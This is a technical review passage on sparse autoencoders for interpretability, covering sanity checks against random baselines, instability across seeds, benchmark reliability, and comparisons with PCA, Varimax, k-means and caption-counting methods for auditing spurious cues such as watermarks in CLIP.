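In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some of their weights held at or near random starting values. They did this in three ways:

- **Fixed directions:** the dictionary's directions stay random, and only the first layer learns when to use them.
- **Nearly fixed directions:** each direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
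- **Fixed first layer:** the weights that detect each feature stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the directions.

If a test measures whether an SAE has learned the model's own features, a fully trained SAE should score much higher on it than these baselines. The table shows results for SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The classification test measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, and the editing test measures how well editing features changes one fact without changing others.

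| SAE | Variation explained | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Nearly fixed directions | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed directions | 57.0% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed first layer | 47.5% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for the SAE with nearly fixed directions predicted its features' activations with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE.

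Training still improved the SAEs. Across two language models and several frozen variants, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on editing. The closest competitor also isn't very random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned, while two random directions in Gemma's space rarely exceed 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

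Their experiment on synthetic data is more worrying for an audit. They built vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

### Random features in CLIP

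Korznikov and colleagues also ran a smaller test on CLIP ViT-B/32. They took the SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had trained on layers 3, 5, 7 and 9, and made copies with entirely random weights. From each SAE they chose features that were active less than 0.1% of the time, and showed ImageNet photographs that activated each feature to different degrees.

Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were more coherent than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. This comparison was made by looking at images rather than computing a score, so it can't show how much training helped. The perturbation score of Klotz and colleagues clearly separated trained SAEs from an untrained one.

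Random features can look coherent because CLIP gives similar vectors to similar images, so the images furthest along a random direction may have something in common. To find out what training the dictionary adds, an auditor could mix features from a trained and a random dictionary and ask reviewers to flag the suspicious ones without knowing which dictionary each came from. If a random feature led them to a watermark, the encoder would still represent that watermark, but such finds would be weaker evidence that training the dictionary helps.

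### Training again with another seed

To compare two dictionaries, a program pairs each feature in one with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine similarity between their directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B. SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their features. TopK SAEs varied more than those with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

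Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the image and text embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. On SigLIP 2 only, they trained five SAEs with different random seeds and 4,096 features each to test whether the same features recurred. The average similarity between paired features was 0.16, but it was 0.92 when they compared only the 512 features with the highest average activation in each run. The common features therefore recurred, while the rare ones changed drastically. Those 512 features accounted for about 99% of all activation.

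Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the proportion of images and captions used to train the SAEs. The most-used features stayed much the same in two-dimensional maps of the CLIP dictionaries.

Many spurious cues are probably among the unstable features. Suppose a watermark feature is active on one image in 1,000, with an activation of 5, and an outdoor feature is active on half the images, with an activation of 0.4. Their average activations are 0.005 and 0.2, so the watermark feature ranks far lower, even though it may determine the prediction on the few images that contain a watermark.

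A cue, such as the rulers beside skin lesions, can also be rare in the images used to train the dictionary but common in a particular task. Training the dictionary on images from the task would probably make the ruler feature more stable but also increase the risk of merging.

More training data may help as well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for language models with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one setup, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction quality approached the reference with much less data, so low reconstruction error doesn't mean the features have stopped changing.

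Some of the instability may come from runs dividing up the same information differently. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence from other researchers that unstable features occupy similar subspaces from run to run. For example, one run might learn perpendicular directions for logos and date stamps, while another learns their sum and their difference. Neither feature in the first run would have a similarity above 0.71 with either feature in the second, but removing both features would remove the same information in each run.

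### Does removing the matching feature have the same effect?

Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects, because two features can point the same way and still be active on different parts of an image. Li therefore compared what happens when each feature in a pair is removed. The study used DINOv2 and SigLIP, not CLIP. If removing the first feature changes the encoder's output by δ, and removing its match changes it by δ′, the error is

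Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

where the sums run over the test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much would just pass.

Li trained five SAEs for each setting in the table and sampled 128 features from each.

| Setting | Dictionary size | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed in all four other runs, of 640 |
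|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

If the two runs had only divided the same information differently, a combination of features from the second run should reproduce the effect of a feature from the first. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second dictionary's features. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 poorly matched pairs, of which at most 11 passed the test. This is evidence against that explanation for these dictionaries, but Li trained them on only 4,000 images, and larger training sets might give better agreement.

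As a control, Li matched features with those of SAEs whose directions stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. This result was almost inevitable, because two features whose directions have cosine similarity c must have an error of at least 1 − c² at the layer where the feature is removed. The best match among 6,144 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.14, which gives an error of at least 0.98. The control shows that pairs rarely pass by chance, but it doesn't show that the trained features are the encoder's own.

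Auditors who want to know whether a suspicious feature recurs can use a check that takes less compute. It compares what the two features add at the edited layer, without running the later layers, and it correctly predicted the outcome for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Neither check involves a classifier, so a feature that passes may still have no influence on predictions.

### Finding the best activations for each image

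Researchers have also tried to make the dictionaries more consistent. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspect that part of the problem is the SAE's first layer, which estimates all the activations in one step. In the earlier example with two neurons, this step estimated the watermark's activation on a picture of a ship as 3.5 instead of 1. Training then adjusts the directions to fit these poor estimates.

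Their method, ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning), replaces the first layer with a search for the best activations for each vector:

1. Hold the directions fixed and find the activations that minimize the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, in 30 small steps.
2. Keep the features that are active and adjust their activations again without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage.
3. Hold the activations fixed and update the directions, with a penalty when features that are active together point in similar directions.

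In the ship example, the first two steps would give both the ship and the watermark an activation of 1.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on the second-to-last layer of CLIP ViT-B/16, training each dictionary with three seeds. The first column shows results for dictionaries with 12,288 features, about 128 of them active at a time. The second column shows the average over nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. MP-SAE chooses active features one at a time, and iSAE is an earlier attempt to improve consistency.

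| Method | Similarity of directions between seeds | Correlation of activations between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| MP-SAE | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| iSAE | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.73 |

In the large dictionary, about 9,000 ConSDL features had an average similarity above 0.7 with their matches in the other runs, compared with about 4,000 for the SAE with an L1 penalty. Some of the additional features were more specific. For example, the L1 dictionary had a feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had separate features for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. This could help an auditor distinguish a logo from the object it appears on, but the auditor would also have to remove more features together.

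Agreement between seeds can be misleading if a dictionary contains many copies of the same feature. Without the penalty on similar directions, ConSDL's score rose to 0.85, but about 5,600 features were near-duplicates, compared with about one when the penalty was used. The method takes more computation than an ordinary SAE, and about a quarter of its features still did not recur at the 0.7 threshold.

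On synthetic data, ConSDL recovered nearly all the true directions, even when some were much rarer than others. Across all the methods tested on this data, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. This supports using agreement as a sign of quality, but only if CLIP's vectors are also sparse sums of directions, as the synthetic ones were.

### Testing the benchmarks

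*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used synthetic data to check SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests for language models. One of these tests, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), is close to what an audit needs. It trains a classifier on biased data, removes the SAE features most associated with the spurious property, and measures how much of the bias disappears.

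Chanin trained 35 SAEs on vectors built from 16,384 known directions and compared each SAE's test scores with how well it recovered those directions. The table also covers sparse probing, which classifies examples using only a few features, and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which checks whether removing one class's features leaves other classes unaffected. The chosen number of features for each test is in parentheses.

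| Test | Correlation with recovery, fewest features | Middle | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.70 (1) | 0.76 (4) | 0.49 (16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10) | 0.46 (100) | 0.60 (500) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10) | −0.15 (100) | −0.64 (500) |

With 500 features removed, better dictionaries tended to get worse SCR scores. A good dictionary may concentrate the spurious property in a few features, so removing 500 would mostly destroy legitimate information. Even with ten removed, a perfect dictionary with the correct directions and activations scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing was the most reliable of the three tests, but with 16 features nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy, so the test barely separated good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

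The audit did not cover CLIP, but the same caution applies to removing background features in Waterbirds. A gain in worst-group accuracy can show that the classifier used the information those features carried, but the dictionary may still represent the background incorrectly.

### What a single run can establish

A feature found in only one run can still lead to a real discovery. For example, Dreyer and colleagues tested the effect of red coloring in skin-lesion images by changing the images, without using the dictionary, so their result would hold even if another SAE had no such feature. Similarly, if removing a feature changes a prediction and suitable controls don't, that effect still holds even if another run has no matching feature.

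Differences between training runs mainly weaken claims that an SAE has found every feature. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as an exhaustive list of what the model uses. Counts such as the four freight-car features with verified flips could change with another seed.

Training several dictionaries makes a search more thorough, provided the auditor keeps features that appear in only one run. Suppose each run independently has a 30% chance of learning a usable watermark feature. With five runs, there is an 83% chance that at least one learns it, but only a 0.2% chance that all five do. If the SAE's design makes it merge watermarks with the subject in every run, more seeds won't help.

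## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

Training an SAE requires choosing a dictionary size and a sparsity level, and an auditor may have to repeat the training with several random seeds. Simpler methods, some decades old, also split embeddings into parts or summarize what a set of images has in common. If a simpler method finds the same spurious features, the SAE isn't worth the extra work.

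### How each method would find a watermark

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the embeddings vary most. An auditor can look at the images at either end of each direction. Rare cues rank low because they add little variance. A watermark that moves an embedding by 1 and appears on 1% of the images adds a variance of about 0.01, while a property that moves half the images by the same amount adds 0.25. The watermark ends up far down the list, where PCA is likely to mix it with other minor properties.

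Varimax rotates the leading PCA components so that each image has a few large values and many close to zero. This can separate a watermark from other properties, but only if PCA kept the watermark's direction.

K-means assigns each vector to exactly one cluster. The embedding of a watermarked kitchen photo can go in a kitchen cluster or a watermark cluster but not both, and the kitchen usually influences the embedding more. K-means is more likely to isolate the watermark when it clusters patch tokens, since a single patch may show little else.

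Like an SAE, non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) rebuilds each vector by adding up parts in amounts that are never negative, but it usually uses far fewer parts. NMF requires data without negative numbers, and CLIP embeddings contain many. A variant called SemiNMF allows negative numbers in the data.

An auditor can also have another model caption the images and count words in the captions, without using the encoder's internal vectors. If "watermark" appears more often in the captions of the images that CLIP ranks highest for a query than in the other captions, watermarks may be raising those images' rank.

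### Recovering known objects

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) compared an SAE with PCA, SemiNMF and k-means. They fitted each method to patch vectors from ImageNet photographs, then tested it on ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined the objects. The encoder was DINOv3, which learns from images alone.

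For each of 151 classes, the researchers picked the single feature that best predicted which patches showed the class. Mean average precision is high if ranking the patches by each class's feature puts the patches showing that class first. Coverage is the share of classes with an average precision of at least 0.3. A feature's purity is the share of its top 16 patches that belong to the same class.

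| Method | Active features per patch | Variation unexplained | Mean average precision | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 1 | 50.8% | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 256 | 28.8% | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 256 | 29.8% | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 379 | 16.6% | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 64 | 20.7% | 0.389 | 57.6% | 0.788 |

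K-means has the highest purity but the lowest average precision, because a group can be pure and still miss most of a class. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patches show a bed, and one group contains 20 of them and nothing else. The group is perfectly pure, but it misses the other 980 bed patches, so its average precision is only about 0.03.

The methods in the main comparison used different numbers of active features, and the SAE with an L1 penalty used more than PCA. This doesn't explain its lead, since the Matryoshka SAE did even better with only 64 active features. Dictionary size may explain part of the lead. The SAEs had 16,384 features and PCA had 256, so an SAE was more likely to contain a good match for any given class. But size alone can't explain the lead, because k-means also had 16,384 groups.

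These results may not carry over to CLIP. Beattie and colleagues also trained an SAE on Perception Encoder, which learns from images and text as CLIP does. Its mean average precision was 0.110 and its coverage 9.2%, barely better than PCA on DINOv3. They didn't test the simpler methods on Perception Encoder. In a separate test on fish photographs, the SAE recovered body parts less reliably when they covered fewer patches, so it may also have trouble recovering small artifacts.

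Dictionaries can also be compared by how many different labels they receive, but this count is weak evidence of how many properties an auditor could recognize, and even weaker evidence of how many are spurious. The CLIP dictionary of Dreyer and colleagues received 5,363 different labels, while PCA on the same vectors can't produce more than 1,024 components, one for each number in the vector. But a labeling program can find a nearest word for almost any direction, so a large random dictionary would probably also receive many different labels.

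### Varimax on CLIP

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* used Varimax to obtain 50 components from CLIP's embeddings. For each component, Varimax squares the images' values and calculates the variance of these squares. It then chooses the rotation that maximizes the sum of these variances.

Suppose two images have the values (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) on two PCA components. All the squared values are about 0.5, so their variance on each component is zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the images' values to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared values on each component are now 1 and 0, which have a variance of 0.25, so the sum of the two variances rises from 0 to 0.5. Each image now has its own component, and the rotation has lost no information.

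Varimax would return 50 components even for pure noise. The researchers therefore compared the embeddings with copies in which they had rotated each image's values at random. ImageNet photographs had significantly more structure than their rotated copies, but images of white noise did not. This is a useful check on the components as a set, though it can't show which individual ones are meaningful.

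The researchers also proved that Varimax finds the correct rotation under certain conditions, including that the underlying concepts occur independently. A spurious feature, by definition, tends to occur with a particular class, so the proof doesn't cover the case that matters most in an audit.

To test the method on spurious features, they rebuilt the embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/32 with and without the suspect components and ran zero-shot classification.

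| Test | Original embeddings | All 50 components | Spurious components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.2% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

Rebuilding the Waterbirds embeddings from all 50 components hardly changed the result, so the large gain came from removing some of them. The researchers did not run a control that removed random components. On CelebA, where they treated eyeglasses as the spurious feature for hair color, removing components added only 0.2 points beyond rebuilding alone.

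The iWildCam result is weaker than the tripling of accuracy suggests. The dataset contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in 182 classes, and the spurious feature is the location. Recall averaged over the classes was only 0.6%, while a classifier that gave every photograph the same answer would get 0.55% (1 in 182). The higher accuracy may therefore come from predicting a common class more often.

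Joseph and colleagues removed SAE features from a CLIP model of the same size and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by at most 14.2 points, compared with 22.6 for Varimax. A method without a sparse dictionary can therefore produce a gain at least as large, but this doesn't prove that Varimax is better, because the two studies started from very different accuracies (22.4% and 38.1%).

Neither result involved discovering an unknown cue. For Waterbirds, the Varimax researchers wrote descriptions that paired a type of bird with a type of background. They then removed components whose closest descriptions had the same background but different birds, so they had to know beforehand that backgrounds were the problem.

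### Deleting concepts and fine-tuning

In *SCoCCA*, Gordon, Levi and Gilboa (2026) compared several methods on CLIP ViT-L/14. Their own method uses canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in the image and text embeddings along which matching pairs vary together. It then describes each image with a sparse combination of the image directions.

The comparison applied the methods to 500 ImageNet classes and matched the resulting directions to the classes. One test deleted a class's direction from an image and measured how far that class's probability fell. Another moved the direction's weight to a second class and measured how far the second class's probability rose.

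| Method | Fall after deletion | Rise after transfer | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoCCA | 0.87 | 0.95 | 74% |
| Varimax | 0.81 | 0.75 | 65% |
| K-means | 0.47 | −0.09 | 53% |
| SpLiCE | 0.20 | 0.36 | 48% |
| NMF | 0.01 | 0.02 | 12% |

Gordon and colleagues found that varimax did much better than k-means, NMF and SpLiCE, so it is probably the strongest of the older methods to compare with an SAE, which they didn't test. Their tests also concern the classes themselves, which are common in the data and have names, while a watermark may be uncommon and have no name.

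Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) directly compared an SAE with PCA on CLIP in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet usually makes it less accurate on unusual versions of the same classes, such as sketches. The researchers tried to prevent this by penalizing changes to the embeddings that the SAE's features can't express, and by discouraging features that were inactive before fine-tuning. For comparison, they either restricted the changes to a few PCA directions or penalized only the size of the changes.

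Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 59.1% accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet. The SAE method reached 64.6%, while PCA and a penalty on the squared size of the changes each reached 64.5%. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from limiting the changes in some way. The SAE's advantage over the size penalty was larger on wildlife photographs from new locations, with an F1 score of 38.1 against 34.7, although the SAE score varied by 1.6 between runs. Morelli and colleagues think the SAE's main advantage is that it shows which features have changed.

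SAEs have also competed with other methods on known spurious correlations. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, present a method called DIAL+ that needs neither class labels nor a description of the cue:

1. Set each SAE feature to zero in turn, and list the features whose removal changes an image's zero-shot prediction.
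2. Find suspicious images, which lie far from the average embedding of their predicted class or have neighbors with different predictions.
3. Select the features that most often change predictions on the suspicious images.
4. Remove the directions of those features from the suspicious images' embeddings.

The first step can select only features that change at least one prediction. On CelebA with CLIP ViT-L/14, DIAL+ raised worst-group accuracy from 73.4% to 85.2%. TIE, which shifts image embeddings along directions taken from text prompts, reached 84.6% but needs extra data.

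DIAL+'s small lead over TIE is encouraging because DIAL+ had less information. But worst-group accuracy measures how well the repair worked, and a repair can work even if some of the selected features are legitimate. The other methods in this CelebA comparison also relied on text prompts or language models, so the comparison doesn't show whether PCA or Varimax directions would have worked as well in the same four steps.

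### Counting words in captions

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, search for spurious features through captions. Their program looks for properties that CLIP favors when it ranks images for a query:

1. BLIP, a captioning model, describes every image.
2. A language model extracts objects and descriptors of at most two words from each caption. The program merges terms that mean the same, such as "tv" and "television", and drops those that appear fewer than ten times.
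3. CLIP ranks the images by their similarity to the query.
4. For each term, the program subtracts its frequency in the whole set from its frequency among the top-ranked images.
5. It repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the images and reports a term only if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The researchers usually also require a difference of at least five percentage points.

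An obvious objection is that the captioning model has biases of its own. Parent and colleagues answer it with a short derivation. Suppose that the captions mention a property in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't. If the property is really present in a share p of the images, the captions mention it in a share

β + (α − β) p.

When the program subtracts the whole set's share from the top-ranked images' share, the first β cancels:

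observed difference = (α − β) × true difference.

The observed difference has the right sign as long as the generated captions mention the property more often when it is present than when it is absent. For example, suppose that 40% of the people in a collection are smiling, compared with 60% in the top-ranked images. If the captions mention 70% of real smiles and wrongly report a smile in 10% of the other images, they mention smiles in 34% of all images and 46% of the top-ranked ones. The observed difference is 12 points instead of 20, but it still shows that CLIP favors smiles.

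The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in both sets, which may be false. Suppose that 40% of the images in each set contain smiles, but the top-ranked photographs are sharper, so the captions mention 90% of the smiles there. The captions would then mention smiles in 42% of the top-ranked images and 34% of the whole set, and the program would report a difference of eight percentage points where none exists. This error is plausible because BLIP, like CLIP, was trained on captioned images, and both may recognize the same kinds of photograph more accurately.

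The clearest result came from an artifact the researchers planted. They converted a random half of a set of television photographs to grayscale and had CLIP ViT-B/16 rank the whole set for the query "expensive". None of the top 20 was in grayscale, which would happen by chance about one time in a million. The program reported "black-and-white" as the most strongly affected term. Because the researchers chose the grayscale photographs at random, the result shows that color affected the ranking. With ordinary photographs, a term such as "tie" may only be correlated with whatever CLIP is responding to.

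Parent and colleagues tested whether the associations recur by using several image-text models to rank two collections of faces for the query "person". They compared 15 term-model pairs that had shown a clear association in the first collection, and 14 had the same sign in the second. For example, one model favored Asian women by 18.7 points in the first collection and 16.8 in the second. The exception was "smiling" in a CLIP model, which went from −8.7 to 2.0. This is good evidence that the associations don't depend on one collection, although a consistent captioning error could also recur in both.

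The researchers also measured how well the terms predict CLIP's rankings. They calculated each image's similarity to the 16 terms with the largest differences, then trained a classifier on these similarities to predict which images were in the top 5%. The average AUC over six queries was 0.93. Averaging their per-query figures gives about 0.79 for similarity to clusters of images and 0.68 for a method that clusters image regions. On jewelry, the captions clearly outperformed the baselines only with 16 terms. With two terms, their AUC was 0.56, below three of the four baselines.

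A high AUC doesn't mean the terms are spurious. A near-synonym of the query would predict the ranking very well, and so would a legitimate property of the subject. None of the four baselines used an SAE, so the test also can't show whether captions find more than a dictionary does.

Captions are likely to miss anything people don't normally mention. There are no obvious words for compression settings or the traces left by a particular camera, and a short caption may omit a faint watermark or a small logo. An SAE can learn directions for such properties, though an auditor may not recognize them. But captions work well for visible objects, and they give the auditor readable terms without a dictionary to label.

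### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody can name the concept in advance. They are responding to SAEs' poor results on language models, which led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAEs lower priority.

Kantamneni and colleagues built classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the language model's original vectors, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including logistic regression and prompting, detected them better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model include a given concept in its answers.

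Peng and colleagues point out that all these tasks start with a named concept. An SAE is at a disadvantage there because its features are computed from the original vector and can't contain more information than that vector. If an auditor already suspects watermarks and has labeled examples, a linear probe is the natural choice. This view fits the finding by Klotz and colleagues that, on images, groups of SAE features matched annotated attributes less well than linear probes did.

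When the concept is unknown, there is nothing to train a probe on. As an example of SAEs working well in this case, Peng and colleagues describe a study of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on headline embeddings, selected features that predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or prompting a language model directly.

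They add that an unreliable feature does less harm in a search than in a classifier. Once a feature suggests a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the SAE. In an audit, they could test a suspected watermark cue by editing watermarks into images. These checks protect against false leads, but they don't help find cues for which the SAE has no usable feature.

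Most of the evidence for this position comes from text. The closest test on images in these comparisons is one that Beattie and colleagues ran on *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different species have evolved almost identical wings. They trained SAEs on 24,800 photographs and ranked the features by how well they separated two lookalike subspecies. With A as the AUC of a feature's highest activation on each image, the score is

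2 × |A − 0.5|,

which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. An expert on the team then examined the top five features for each of three pairs. Between 60% and 100% of them matched traits that biologists already use to tell the butterflies apart. One highly ranked image even turned out to be a specimen with the wrong species label.

An auditor could rank features for two classes of truck in the same way, and a feature for a logo that appears on only one class should rank near the top. The butterfly test suggests that an SAE can find relevant features without anyone specifying them in advance. However, biologists already knew the traits, and Beattie and colleagues did not rank PCA or Varimax components for comparison.

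Simpler methods can also find unknown cues without starting from a named concept. Neuhaus and colleagues found 322 harmful spurious features of ImageNet classes among directions they obtained with a form of PCA. Any advantage SAEs have must therefore be in finding more cues or making them easier to recognize.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares an SAE, PCA, Varimax and a captioning program on the same CLIP model when the people looking for spurious cues don't know them in advance. The planted-cue test proposed earlier could include all four. Separate teams would use the same images and have the same amount of time, and the dictionary methods would share one labeling program. The cues should include some that are easy to name, such as a logo, and some that are hard to name, such as a compression setting, because the choice of cues could otherwise determine which method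 does best.

The time limit matters because the methods produce lists of very different lengths. Suppose an SAE's 12,000 features include eight of ten planted cues, while 50 Varimax components include four. An auditor with time to inspect only 600 SAE features in random order would see, on average, 5% of the eight cues, or less than one, but could inspect every Varimax component and see all four. The auditor would need a good way to rank the SAE's features before its larger dictionary gave any advantage.
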